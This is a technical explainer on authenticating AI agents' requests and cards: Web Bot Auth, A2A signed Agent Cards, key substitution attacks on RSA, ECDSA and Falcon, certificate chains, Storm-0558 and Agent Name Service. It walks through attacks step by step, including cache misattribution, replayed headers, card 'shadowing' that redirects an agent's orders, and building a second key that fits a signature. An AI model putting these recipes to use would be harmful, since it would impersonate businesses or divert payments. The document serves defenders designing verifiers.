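5. Lyle Press reads the address in Signature-Agent. Unless it already has the keys from there, it fetches Harbour Books' key directory, a JSON file at a reserved path on the domain. It must use TLS, the protocol that encrypts a web connection and authenticates the server's host name, and it must not follow redirects to another address.
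6. Lyle Press picks the key in the directory that matches keyid, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and runs Verify.

If Verify returns 1, Lyle Press has paired the URL it fetched with a key it found there. It can then log, limit, allow or block that URL, much as websites now do with IP addresses.

The keyid is a thumbprint, a SHA-256 hash of the public key in a standard JSON form. The operator can't choose it, and Lyle Press can recompute it to check that the keys in the directory are labelled correctly. This check would catch an error in the draft, where two examples contain the same Ed25519 key but one gives a thumbprint beginning NFcWBst6 and the other gives one beginning poqkLGiy. A key has only one SHA-256 thumbprint, so at least one label is wrong.

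The agent writes the Signature-Agent header, so before the fetch the header proves no more than the name field in the original order. Meunier and Major write that "an unresolved Signature-Agent is a claim rather than an identity." They forbid a verifier to base any policy on the address until the verifier has connected it to a key that verifies the request.

An impostor who writes harbourbooks.example in the header sends Lyle Press to the real shop's directory, which doesn't list the impostor's key. Lyle Press then can't attribute the request to Harbour Books. In the notation of the "speaks for" logic, Lyle Press needs the statement

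URL says (K ⇒ URL)

and it must get this statement from the URL, not from K. The TLS connection supplies it. The handoff axiom then yields K ⇒ URL, on the assumption that the connection really leads to the named host, for which Lyle Press relies on the domain's certificate.

Because the identifier is an address, Harbour Books can change its key without losing its record with Lyle Press. A did:key identifier doesn't allow this. But Lyle Press has to trust whoever controls the web server at that address. An intruder who could edit the directory could add a key and sign as Harbour Books without having the agent's private key.

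The draft also allows a pointer to a key set elsewhere on a host, or to a metadata document that leads to one. These give a weaker result, because TLS authenticates the host but not the path. On a site where customers have their own pages, any customer could publish keys under its own path, and a valid signature would identify only that page. The directory's path is reserved for the domain's operator, so keys found there can represent the whole domain.

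Like a recipient of JWTs, Lyle Press is fetching from an address that a stranger supplied. Meunier and Major can't require a list of permitted addresses, because they want the protocol to work between strangers. They instead recommend that the verifier limit the file size, the number of keys, and the time the fetch can take, and that it refuse to contact private network addresses.

A fetch may also fail because Harbour Books' server is down. Meunier and Major therefore recommend three outcomes: verified, invalid, and unverified. The third is for cases where Lyle Press lacks the information to decide. They warn against counting a failed fetch as evidence against the signer. If Lyle Press already holds the key from another source, it can still verify the signature, but it may attribute the request only to the holder of that key.

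### Why the verifier must look up the address and key together

Fetching a directory for every request would be slow, so verifiers store the keys they have fetched. A thumbprint is practically unique to its key, which makes it tempting to file stored keys by thumbprint alone. This opens the way to an attack in which nobody breaks or steals a key. Say that a company at bulkreader.example wants to copy Lyle Press's whole catalogue and have somebody else take the blame:

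1. The company publishes its own key, A, at bulkreader.example and sends Lyle Press an ordinary signed request. Lyle Press fetches the directory and stores A under its thumbprint, t.
2. The company then sends 50,000 more requests. It signs them with A and gives t as the keyid, but writes harbourbooks.example in the Signature-Agent header.
3. Lyle Press looks up t, finds A in its store, and runs Verify. The result is 1, because the holder of A did sign these requests, false address included.
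4. Lyle Press takes the address from the header, records 50,000 page requests against Harbour Books, and blocks the shop's real agent.

Lyle Press never fetched Harbour Books' directory, since it already had a key that worked. As Meunier and Major point out, the victim can neither detect nor stop this. Harbour Books could replace every key in its directory and the false requests would still pass verification.

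Their rule is that verifiers must look up keys by the pair of URL and key. In step 3, Lyle Press would search for t under harbourbooks.example and find nothing. Even if it fetched the shop's directory, it wouldn't find A there, so it would have no grounds for attributing the requests to Harbour Books. The mistake resembles the one in node-jose, but it is easier to miss because the key did come from a source outside the message, and Lyle Press had correctly established that A belongs to bulkreader.example. It then discarded the name it had fetched with the key and used the one in the request instead.

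The same key can legitimately appear under several domains, so anyone can copy Harbour Books' public key into their own directory. The copy doesn't let them sign anything, and the signature on the shop's requests still covers the name harbourbooks.example. But it could confuse a verifier that stores other information about each domain, such as a crawler's name or purpose. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that a directory's server sign its response with each key it lists, and that each signature cover the host name the verifier requested. Someone with only the public key can't produce such a signature.

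They require this signature when a verifier gets its keys from a third party's list and wants to attribute requests to the URLs in that list. Without the signature, whoever compiled the list could attach any key to any URL. A list that contains only directory URLs avoids the problem because the verifier fetches the keys itself.

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose such lists in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. Each entry either links to a card or contains one inline. A card is a JSON file giving an agent's name, contact address, purpose, expected request rate and keys. They warn that malicious parties may list properties that aren't theirs. When a verifier fetches a card from its URL, the card must repeat that URL exactly. This ties the card to the URL, but the name on the card remains self-asserted. A registry helps Lyle Press find agents, but whether Lyle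 Press can rely on it for their names depends on what the registry's operator checks before adding an entry.

### What a valid result leaves out

A verified request shows that someone holding a key listed at a particular URL signed certain parts of it. Meunier and Major say that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

Each of these omissions matters to Lyle Press. An impostor can register harbourbooks-orders.example, publish a key there and pass every check, because the result correctly identifies the domain but not its owner, which Lyle Press has to find out separately. Even if the domain is the right one, the agent may be running at a hosting company Lyle Press has never heard of, or acting on a prompt injection.

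An operator with a bad record can also drop its URL and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The URL is therefore more useful for approving agents than for blocking them. An agent on Lyle Press's list of approved customers has a reason to keep its URL, but a blocked agent can get around the block by moving to a new domain.

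### Reusing a signature on a different request

The minimum signature covers little of the request. In one of the draft's examples, the signed text has three lines: the host name, the address in Signature-Agent, and the parameters. It doesn't include the method (GET to read a page, POST to submit something), the path of the page, or the body, where an order would be.

Suppose Harbour Books' agent requests Lyle Press's catalogue at nine in the morning and signs only the host name, with an expiry 24 hours later. TLS hides the request from outsiders, but somebody with access to a proxy or a server log may be able to copy its three signature headers. At nine in the evening, that person attaches them to a new request ordering 400 copies. All three signed lines are the same as in the morning, so Verify returns 1, and the agent appears to have signed the order.

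Agents can narrow the signature by also signing the request's method and path. The morning's signature would then fail on the order, because it covers GET and the catalogue's path. But somebody who copied the headers of a genuine order could still change 40 copies to 400, because the quantity is in the body, which the signature doesn't cover. To protect the body, the agent has to add a Content-Digest header containing a hash of the body, and sign that header too. Lyle Press must then also check that the hash matches the body it received.

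Meunier and Major leave the body hash optional. Most automated traffic only reads pages and has no body, and a compulsory hash would stop agents from sending data as they produce it. This is reasonable for crawlers but a poor default for purchases, where a signature that meets the minimum requirements doesn't even protect the quantity ordered. Lyle Press would do well to refuse any order whose signature leaves out the method, the path or the Content-Digest header.

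A short time limit or a single-use number is still needed to guard against exact copies. The draft leaves both largely to the verifier, recommending only that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that Cloudflare advises a limit of about a minute because it doesn't check whether a number has appeared before. That check is harder for a large site, because two servers may receive the same number at the same moment and need a shared record that lets only one of them accept it.

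Several of the draft's sample signatures remain valid for a hundred years so that programmers can keep using them as tests. Meunier and Major warn against copying these expiry times.

### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies give each other tasks. A signature in A2A can help the sender of a task check the recipient. If Lyle Press had an agent that took orders, the press would publish an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes the agent and gives the address for sending it work. Harbour Books' agent would read the card before placing an order, so Harbour Books would now be the verifier.

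*A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes an attack that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives tasks. Harbour Books' agent would see the familiar description and send its order, perhaps with payment details, to the attacker.

Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card. The publisher puts the card's JSON into a canonical form and signs it in the format JWTs use. The signature's header can contain a "kid" label and a "jku" address. In the procedure Ghumare describes, the verifier downloads the key set from that address and picks the key with that label.

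The "jku" pointer also causes trouble in JWTs. An attacker can copy Lyle Press's card, change the address for tasks, sign the card with a fresh key, and point "jku" to a key set on the attacker's own server. A client that follows the pointer and checks nothing else will find the signature valid. As Ghumare concludes, signing secures the card's integrity but doesn't establish its publisher's identity. The client still has to decide whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

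A2A does not specify how the client connects the key to an organisation. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software company API7, says that cards may carry signatures, that clients should verify any they find, and that each client needs its own policy on which issuers to accept and how to obtain their keys. Web Bot Auth is stricter because it defines which address a key represents and forbids attribution to any other.

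Some A2A software avoids the pointer. Zeph, a Rust implementation, uses a user-configured store of trusted keys and never follows the "jku" address on a card. Its developers give server-side request forgery as the reason, but the design also stops an attacker from choosing the key. The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, includes a card-signing example that leaves the "jku" field empty. During a key changeover, the server in that example signs with both the old and new keys so that clients trusting either one can continue. Both designs are safe against the copied card, but somebody has to put the right keys into each client first.

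A client could instead require "jku" to point to the domain from which it downloaded the card. It would then know that the same domain published the card and the key. But if the client downloaded the card directly from that domain over TLS, it already knew where the card came from, so the signature adds little. A signature is more useful for a card from a registry or a stored copy, because the client then has no direct connection to the publisher. For such a card, the client must already know which domain or key to expect.

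### Who signs requests today

Most adopters of request signing have been large companies. Cloudflare published its proposal for Web Bot Auth on 15 May 2025 and began accepting the signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July. On 28 August it added a category for agents directed by individual users. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard adopted the same foundation for payments by shopping agents. Rijo, who gives these dates, also lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as senders of signed requests. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support.

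Google added an entry for Google-Agent to its crawler documentation on 20 March 2026 and published instructions for verifying its signatures on 4 May. Google calls the system experimental and signs only some of the agent's requests, so a website that rejects unsigned requests as fake would block some genuine Google traffic. Google advises website owners to keep checking IP addresses and DNS records by default and to use signatures as a supplement.

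These names show that major operators can sign, but not how much traffic is signed. Rijo reports that machines now make about 57 percent of web requests, a figure that includes all automated clients. Signing browser traffic also doesn't cover other channels, such as MCP tool calls.

Most websites currently leave the check to a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic on their behalf. If Lyle Press did so, it would see only that company's report of the result and would have to trust it. Cloudflare also requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified, so a valid signature isn't enough for an unknown bookshop's agent, although the protocol was designed to allow this.

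The signing key may also belong to the service hosting the agent rather than to the customer using it. Amazon signs the browser traffic of agents on Bedrock AgentCore with the service's own key, and plans separate keys for customers. If Harbour Books and the impostor both rented agents there today, their requests would verify under the same Amazon key, so Lyle Press couldn't tell them apart by their signatures.

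## When one signature verifies under two keys

In some signature schemes, the impostor can also build a new key to fit an existing signature. Suppose Harbour Books' agent has signed an order, and the impostor can read both the order and the signature. The impostor can compute a second public key under which the same signature on the same order also verifies, and then present the order as its own.

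Unforgeability doesn't rule this out, since it only prevents forgeries under the victim's own key. Pornin and Stern observe in *Digital Signatures Do Not Guarantee Exclusive Ownership* that a signature transfers trust from a public key to the signed data, while some applications need to transfer trust from the data to the key. A verifier does the latter if it concludes that K′ must belong to Harbour Books because Harbour Books made the signature and the signature verifies under K′.

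### A small RSA example

An RSA public key consists of a modulus n, which is the product of two primes, and an exponent e. The verifier hashes the message to a number h and accepts the signature s if s^e leaves remainder h when divided by n, written s^e ≡ h (mod n). Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private exponent and sign. Real moduli are typically 2,048 bits long, and signers pad the hash first, but small numbers are enough to illustrate the attack.

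Let Harbour Books' key be n = 473 and e = 193, and let the order hash to 5. The agent's private exponent is 37, and its signature is 3, the remainder of 5^37. Since 473 = 11 × 43, the signature can be checked modulo each prime:

- Modulo 11, 3^5 = 243 ≡ 1, so the powers of 3 repeat every 5 steps. As 193 = 38·5 + 3, 3^193 ≡ 3^3 = 27 ≡ 5.
- Modulo 43, the powers of 3 repeat every 42 steps, and 193 = 4·42 + 25, so 3^193 ≡ 3^25. Repeated squaring gives 3^8 ≡ 25 and 3^16 ≡ 23. Then 3^25 = 3^16 · 3^8 · 3 ≡ 23 · 25 · 3 = 1,725 = 40·43 + 5 ≡ 5.

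Both 11 and 43 divide 3^193 − 5, so 473 does too, and the signature is valid.

The impostor now publishes the key n′ = 119, e′ = 5. Since 3^5 = 243 = 2·119 + 5, the signature 3 on the hash value 5 is also valid under this key. The impostor knows that 119 = 7 × 17, so it can compute the private exponent, 29, and use it to sign other messages. It could therefore pass a test that asks it to prove it holds the private key.

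It can even make the signature valid for a different order. With the same modulus and exponent 19, 3^19 ≡ 10 (mod 119), so the signature 3 verifies for an order that hashes to 10.

### How attackers choose the modulus

Finding an exponent e′ such that s^e′ ≡ h (mod n′) is a discrete logarithm problem. Solving it is infeasible for a well-chosen large modulus, but here the attacker chooses the modulus. In Cryptopals' programming exercise *Duplicate-Signature Key Selection in ECDSA (and RSA)*, the attacker looks for primes p and q such that p − 1 and q − 1 have only small factors. The Pohlig–Hellman method then splits the large search into a small one for each factor.

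In the toy case, the attacker searches for the exponent modulo 7 − 1 = 6 and modulo 17 − 1 = 16, gets 5 both times, and combines the answers into e′ = 5. The attacker has to choose the primes carefully, because for some choices no exponent exists. For a real key, the attacker also makes n′ larger than the victim's modulus so that the signature and the padded hash fit. The result is a valid RSA key that is unusual only in having a very large exponent, where most keys have 65537.

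A verifier that accepts only 65537 would reject such a key. That blocks this recipe, though it doesn't prove that no other exists.

Fixed parameters give a firmer guarantee in ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. An ECDSA public key is a point Q = d·G, where d is the private key and G is a base point. The verifier computes u₁ and u₂ from the hash and the signature, then checks that u₁G + u₂Q gives the right point R. If users may choose their own base point, an attacker can pick any d′, set G′ = (u₁ + u₂d′)⁻¹R, and publish Q′ = d′G′ with G′ as its base point, which makes the equation hold. This method fails if everybody must use the same G. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that ECDSA with a fixed base point resists key substitution.

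### The Let's Encrypt flaw of 2015

Let's Encrypt is a free certification authority that issues website certificates automatically, through a protocol called ACME. On 11 August 2015, about six weeks before the major browsers added Let's Encrypt to their trusted issuers, Andrew Ayer reported that an attacker could obtain certificates for other people's domains. Ayer's account of the flaw appeared on agwa.name as *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015). Had Harbour Books used the draft protocol, the attack would have gone like this:

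1. Harbour Books opens an account under its public key K and asks for a certificate for harbourbooks.example. Let's Encrypt sends it a random token.
2. Harbour Books signs the token and publishes the signature σ in the domain's DNS records, which only the domain's administrator can edit. Let's Encrypt checks σ and issues the certificate. The record stays where it is.
3. The attacker opens its own account, asks for a certificate for the same domain, and receives a different token.
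4. It builds an RSA key K′ under which σ is a valid signature on the new token, and changes its account key to K′.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches σ from the DNS, finds that it verifies under K′, and concludes that the attacker put it there.

The attacker would have received a certificate for harbourbooks.example without touching the domain, and could have used it to intercept the shop's web traffic. Ayer also found a cruder key that would have worked. With e′ = 1 and n′ = s − h, the condition s ≡ h (mod n′) always holds, and Go's RSA code, which Let's Encrypt used, accepted such keys.

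Let's Encrypt soon stopped clients from starting a challenge under one account key and finishing it under another. ACME's designers then replaced the published signature with a hash of a token and the account's public key. To claim that record, an attacker would need a different key and token with the same hash. Let's Encrypt turned off the old challenges on 19 November 2015.

Jackson and colleagues report that Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Kobeissi missed the flaw when they analysed the vulnerable draft with an automated prover, and rated it stronger than an earlier draft that was in fact safe. In their model, a signature could verify under only one key. When Jackson and colleagues removed that assumption, their own prover, Tamarin, found the attack in 53 seconds.

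### Three properties beyond unforgeability

Cremers and colleagues define three further properties that a verifier might wrongly take for granted.

**Exclusive ownership** means a signature verifies under only one public key. In the strictest version, an attacker breaks the property by producing two different keys pk₁ and pk₂, two messages m₁ and m₂, and one signature σ such that Verify(pk₁, m₁, σ) = Verify(pk₂, m₂, σ) = 1. The attacker may generate both keys. In weaker versions, the attacker starts from an honest signer's key and signatures. Cryptographers call the property "conservative" if it covers attacks that keep the original message and "destructive" if it covers attacks that change it. In *Cryptographic Signatures, Surprising Pitfalls, and LetsEncrypt*, Wong finds the attacks easier to remember as key substitution and message key substitution.

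**Message-bound signatures** verify for only one message under a given key. The attacker is usually the signer. If Harbour Books could create a key and a signature that verified for both an order for 400 copies and an order for 4, it could take delivery of 400 and later insist it had signed for 4.

**Non-resignability** means nobody can turn a signature on a message they haven't seen into a signature on that message under their own key. RSA lacks this property. In the toy example, anyone can compute 3^193 modulo 473, recover the hash value 5, and sign it with another key without reading the order. If Harbour Books sent Lyle Press an encrypted bid with such a signature beside it, a rival could copy the encrypted bid and attach its own signature. Jackson and colleagues found an attack of this kind on DRKey, a protocol that internet routers use to agree on keys. Colluding routers could re-sign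 a key they couldn't read and bill for traffic that an honest router had carried.

### Which schemes have these properties

The table gives the results as first published. The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues, and the rest from Cremers and colleagues.

| Scheme | Exclusive ownership | Message-bound | Non-resignable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-PSS | no | conjectured | no |
| ECDSA, fixed base point | yes | no | conjectured |
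| Ed25519, original and IETF versions | yes | no | yes |
| Ed25519 in libsodium | yes | yes | yes |
| Dilithium | yes | yes | yes |
| Falcon | no | yes | no |
| SPHINCS+ | unproved | yes | unproved |

Ed25519, the scheme in the Harbour Books example, resists key substitution because the signer hashes the public key together with the message. But if a signer uses one of a few special points on the curve as a public key, the part of the verification equation that depends on the message can drop out, and one signature is then valid for almost any message. The software library libsodium rejects these points, but Go's standard library still accepted them in 2019. A verifier that needs to hold an agent's owner to a signed order should use a library that rejects them.

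Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ are designed to resist quantum computers, but that doesn't protect them from key substitution. Falcon's public key is a polynomial h, and each signature contains a short polynomial s₂. The verifier hashes the message to a polynomial c, computes s₁ = c − s₂h, and accepts if s₁ and s₂ are short enough. An attacker can publish h′ = s₂⁻¹c, which makes s₁ zero. Cremers and colleagues estimate that s₂ is invertible in 92 or 96 percent of signatures, depending on the version, and give another construction for the rest. Both constructions produce a public key without a private one, so requesting a fresh signature would stop this attacker, but not the one with the RSA key.

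NIST published its final standards for Dilithium and SPHINCS+ in August 2024, as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA still hashes the public key with the message and includes the resulting digest in the signature, which gave Dilithium exclusive ownership. Düzlü and Struck later proved exclusive ownership and a weak form of non-resignability for SPHINCS+ in *The Role of Message-Bound Signatures for the Beyond UnForgeability Features*, leaving open only the case where the attacker generates both keys. Falcon's designers have announced that they will add the missing properties. The 2021 attack therefore applies to the version of Falcon submitted then, and users need to check which version their library implements.

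### The BUFF transform

Cremers and colleagues also give a general repair, called BUFF (Beyond UnForgeability Features). The signer computes a digest of the message and its own public key, signs the digest, and appends it to the signature:

h = H(m, pk)

σ* = (Sign(sk, h), h)

The verifier recomputes h from the message and the key it is using, compares the result with the appended digest, and then checks the signature on h. If σ* were valid for both (m₁, pk₁) and (m₂, pk₂), then H(m₁, pk₁) and H(m₂, pk₂) would both equal h, so someone would have found two inputs with the same hash. This argument covers both exclusive ownership and message-bound signatures. The digest lengthens a Falcon signature by 64 bytes, from 1,280 to 1,344, while Dilithium needs no change.

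Non-resignability turned out to be harder. In *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform*, Don, Fehr and colleagues showed that no scheme, including BUFF, can satisfy the original definition. The definition allows the attacker some side information about the hidden message, and this information can contain the new signature the attacker is supposed to produce. They say their attack has no direct practical impact, since real attackers can't usually choose the side information. *Hide-and-Seek and the non-resignability* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) then proved that BUFF meets nearly the strongest definition still possible, if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function.

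Real hash functions process their input block by block. In *Sandwich BUFF*, Fehr, Huang and Kastner (2025) found that an attacker who learns an intermediate value can still re-sign the message, and they proposed a small change to BUFF that prevents this. None of these results affects exclusive ownership or message-bound signatures, which matter more for agents whose orders the verifier can read.

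A lighter transform signs H(m, pk) but doesn't append the hash. Düzlü and Struck proved that this protects against every attack known to matter in practice if the original scheme has message-bound signatures. New schemes may lack these protections. *Hash your Keys before Signing*, by Aulbach, Düzlü and colleagues, examined 17 candidates in a later NIST competition and found that only five had all of them. The competition lists the properties as desirable but doesn't require them. The other 12 candidates included Vox, whose designers had tried to get the properties by hashing only part of the public key.

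### What an agent should sign

An agent's designer often can't control which signature scheme a customer or library will use. The safest rule is to put the signer's full public key, or a hash of it, into the signed text, along with the intended recipient and the context. The verifier must then check that the key in the text is the one it is using to verify the signature.

Jackson and colleagues found a case where this would have protected ordinary signed requests. In a widely used handshake from the WS-Security standard, a client sends an encrypted request with a signature and its certificate. An attacker can replace the certificate with one for a different key that also fits the client's signature. The server finds the signature valid, takes the attacker for the sender, and encrypts the reply to the attacker's key. If the request contained a password, the reply might contain a login token.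 The standard's designers had tried to tie each reply to its request by having the server sign the client's signature, but a signature that fits two keys doesn't identify the client. Jackson and colleagues recommend that the server sign the original message and the original public key instead, and they used Tamarin to verify that this removes the attack.

The attacker can profit even if it never reads a message. In an identity-misbinding attack, two honest parties share a secret session key, but one of them is wrong about who the other is. Suppose Harbour Books' agent opens a session with Lyle Press using an older protocol called Station-to-Station. Each side sends a public value, from which both can compute a session key that no eavesdropper can. Each then signs the pair of values and protects the signature with a code computed from the session key. A rival shop, Marlow Books, controls the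 network between them:

1. Harbour Books' agent sends its certificate, its signature σ on the two values, and the code that protects σ.
2. Marlow Books holds up the message. It can't replace σ, because it doesn't have the session key and so can't compute a new code.
3. It builds a key under which σ verifies on the same two values, and gets a certificate for that key in its own name.
4. It replaces Harbour Books' certificate with its own and sends the message on.
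5. Lyle Press finds the certificate, signature and code all valid, and concludes that it is talking to Marlow Books.

If Harbour Books' agent now sends a 500-euro prepaid voucher through the session, Lyle Press credits it to Marlow Books. The certificate is accurate, since Marlow Books does hold the key listed in it. The timing would be difficult if the issuer took days to approve a certificate, but it might not be if the issuer were automated.

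Blake-Wilson and Menezes, who discovered this attack, suggested that each side also sign both parties' names. Baek and Kim then showed that names alone aren't enough. Marlow Books can write a new text containing its own name and build a key under which σ verifies on that text, because it can choose the name before it computes the key. If the text must also contain the key, each change to the key changes the hash that the key has to fit, and this method of building an RSA key no longer works. For session protocols, Jackson and colleagues verified another remedy, in which both sides compute the session key from the shared secret and the two names. Harbour Books and Lyle Press would then compute different keys, and the voucher would be unreadable.

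Naming the recipient prevents a simpler abuse that works with any signature scheme. If the signed order says only "40 copies at 12 euros", Lyle Press could pass it to another publisher, which could bill Harbour Books for a second shipment. The context should include the type of message, the order number and an expiry time. Without the message type, an attacker might get the agent to sign a harmless-looking login challenge whose text also works as an order.

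Web Bot Auth already follows much of this rule, because its signatures cover both the key's thumbprint and the recipient's host name.

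## Certificate chains: who checked the name

Signing the key along with the order establishes which key made the signature, but Lyle Press still has to connect that key to Harbour Books. If the two companies have never dealt with each other, Lyle Press will usually rely on a certificate. In practice it relies on a chain of certificates, because an issuer keeps its most valuable key offline and uses it only to certify other keys, which it uses for routine signing.

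### Checking a chain of three certificates

Suppose the trade register lets each member shop certify its own agents. Harbour Books' agent then sends its order with three certificates:

- The root certificate contains the register's key R. The register signed it with R's own private key.
- The issuer certificate contains Harbour Books' issuing key I. The register signed it, and it permits I to certify names at harbourbooks.example and below, but not to appoint further issuers.
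- The agent certificate contains the agent's key K and the name purchasing.harbourbooks.example. Harbour Books signed it with the private key for I, and it permits K to sign orders for 90 days.

Cooper, Santesson and colleagues set out the usual procedure in the 2008 internet standard for certificates. The verifier works down from the trust anchor and rejects the chain if any check fails. Each check stops a different impostor:

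1. Lyle Press checks that R is already on its own list of trust anchors. An impostor can make a root certificate, call it "Book Trade Register" and build a flawless chain beneath it, but the key in that root won't be on the list.
2. It verifies the issuer certificate with R and the agent certificate with I. This stops an impostor who takes the genuine agent certificate and replaces K with K′.
3. It checks the dates on both. This stops somebody who finds last year's agent key on a discarded disk.
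4. It checks that the issuer certificate permits I to sign certificates, and that the chain is no longer than the register allows. This stops the holder of an ordinary agent key from certifying other keys.
5. It checks the agent's name against the names I may certify. Marlow Books, the rival shop, is also a member, and its issuing key is limited to marlowbooks.example. If it certifies a key of its own as purchasing.harbourbooks.example, the signatures and dates are all correct and only this check fails.
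6. It checks the permitted uses. Harbour Books' web server has a key and certificate of its own, for identifying the website. An intruder on the server could sign an order with that key, but the certificate doesn't allow this use.
7. It checks whether anyone has withdrawn a certificate in the chain. This stops a thief who copied the agent's private key last week, provided that Harbour Books has noticed and reported the theft.

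Lyle Press then verifies the order itself under K and compares the certified name with the customer it is about to bill. Programmers can easily forget this comparison, because a genuine Marlow Books agent passes all seven checks with its own certificate.

In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike reported that Internet Explorer didn't make the fourth check, so anyone with an ordinary certificate for their own website could use its key to certify a key for any other domain. The browser was in effect applying the handoff axiom without limit, because it let the holder of a key that spoke for one name choose keys to speak for any other.

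The fifth check has a gap because a restriction on domain names doesn't cover other kinds of names. Marlow Books could issue a certificate with agent.marlowbooks.example in the domain field and "Harbour Books purchasing agent" in a free-text field. The chain would pass, and software that displayed the free text would show the wrong shop. Lyle Press should bill according to the domain field, which the restriction does cover.

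### Storm-0558: a genuine key for the wrong accounts

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group based in China that broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

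Microsoft's login service signs a token for each user who logs in, and its mail service opens a mailbox to anyone with a valid token for that mailbox. Microsoft used separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and for company and government accounts. The group had obtained a consumer signing key from 2016, so it could sign its own tokens. If the mail service had checked tokens correctly, the group could have opened only consumer mailboxes.

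According to Microsoft, the damage went further because of a missing check. In 2018 the company began publishing both sets of keys at one address, to help developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. Its software library verified a token's signature but didn't automatically check whether the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. Microsoft's mail developers began using the shared address in 2022 and assumed the library did both checks. From then on, the mail service would accept a token that named a State Department employee but was signed with the consumer key.

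In the "speaks for" logic, the key spoke only for consumer accounts, but the mail service accepted it for every account. Enforcing the JSON Web Token rule that a key must belong to the issuer named in the token would have stopped the attack. The panel reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The theft alone would have exposed only consumer accounts, and the others were exposed because the mail service didn't make this check.

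Lyle Press would make the same mistake if it kept the keys of 200 bookshops in one file and accepted any order that verified under one of them. Marlow Books could then sign an order naming Harbour Books as the customer. As with keys fetched from web directories, the software has to look up the name and the key together.

### Which fields an issuer can verify

These checks cover only the certificates and the keys in them. They do not show whether the issuer verified the information before signing, so the chain is no more reliable than the issuer's own checks. An agent's certificate may contain several kinds of information, some of which the issuer can check more reliably than others.

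| Field | What an issuer can verify | What it usually copies from the applicant | What can change after issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Control, by asking for a random token in the domain's DNS records or on its website | Nothing | The owner sells the domain or lets it lapse |
| Legal entity | Its registration, in a company register, and the applicant's authority, by contacting the company | Trading names | The company merges, closes or changes its name |
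| Deployment | The host and location, if the issuer also runs the platform | The description, such as "production, Frankfurt" | The operator moves the agent |
| Model name | Little, from outside | The name | The operator or the model's supplier swaps the model |
| Version | That the number has the right form | The number | Every software update |
| Instance | That the applicant could use the private key | Which running copy has the key | The copy stops, or someone copies the key |

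To check the software fields, an issuer would need evidence from the machine itself, which certificates based on attestation are meant to provide. Without it, the issuer is passing on the operator's description. That description may well be honest, but the issuer's signature doesn't make it more reliable.

The instance field doesn't guarantee that only one copy of an agent is using an identity. An applicant normally signs its certificate request with the new private key, which proves that it can use the key. Sharif's framework requires any two running copies of an agent to have different identities, and forbids moving an identity to another copy without the issuer's consent. But an issuer can't enforce either rule if the operator copies the private key to a second machine, because both machines would produce the same kind of signature.

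Facts that an issuer did verify also go out of date. In March 2026, browser makers and certificate issuers cut the maximum life of a public website certificate to 200 days, and they plan to reduce it to 47 days by 2029. Those limits are reasonable for domains, which rarely change hands, but an operator can replace a model the same day its certificate arrives. Sharif's sample credential lists version 1.0.0 and lasts three months, so the version number could be outdated before the credential expires.

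Even a correctly verified company name can mislead. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate, the type with the strictest checks on the applicant's legal identity. The payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware. Carroll's company existed and had that name, so the issuer had made no mistake, but the Safari browser displayed the name without the state. A certificate therefore needs an identifier that only one company can have, such as its registration number together with its jurisdiction.

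### How an honest issuer can sign a false name

Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed standard that names agents by internet domain. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), described a universal directory of agents identified by certificates. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a more detailed system for registering agents. The paper opens with an example in which a company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker registers a look-alike domain and gets a valid certificate for it, and the payment agent can't tell it from the supplier's real domain.

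Under their April draft, Harbour Books would register its purchasing agent as follows:

1. It sends a registration authority the agent's domain, version number, network address and display name, together with a certificate request.
2. The registration authority checks that Harbour Books controls the domain, using ACME, the protocol behind Let's Encrypt.
3. The registration authority obtains two certificates. One comes from a public issuer and covers the domain, like any website's certificate. The other comes from a private issuer and covers a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.5.0.purchasing.harbourbooks.example. The private issuer is necessary because industry rules forbid names of this form in public website certificates.
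4. It enters the registration in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes.

The impostor can go through the same steps with its look-alike domain, harbourbooks-orders.example, and enter "Harbour Books purchasing agent" as the display name. An optional field takes a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide. LEIs are public, so if Harbour Books has one, the impostor can copy it from the database.

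The registration authority checks the domain correctly and finds nothing wrong. The draft's validations also include comparing the hashes of metadata files, looking for DNSSEC (a system for signing DNS records), and separately checking the organisation "when applicable". The draft describes no check of the display name or the LEI, and in its worked example both pass unchanged from the applicant's request into the log entry. The impostor's chosen name would then appear in a permanent public record signed by two honest services.

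ANS has three tiers of verification. Bronze covers the certificates, Silver adds a fingerprint of the server's certificate in the DNS, and Gold adds the log entry. The impostor can pass all three, because each confirms a registration that really took place. So the minimum ANS registration doesn't solve the problem that Courtney and colleagues open with. Lyle Press needs the separate check of the organisation, unless it already knows that the shop's domain is harbourbooks.example.

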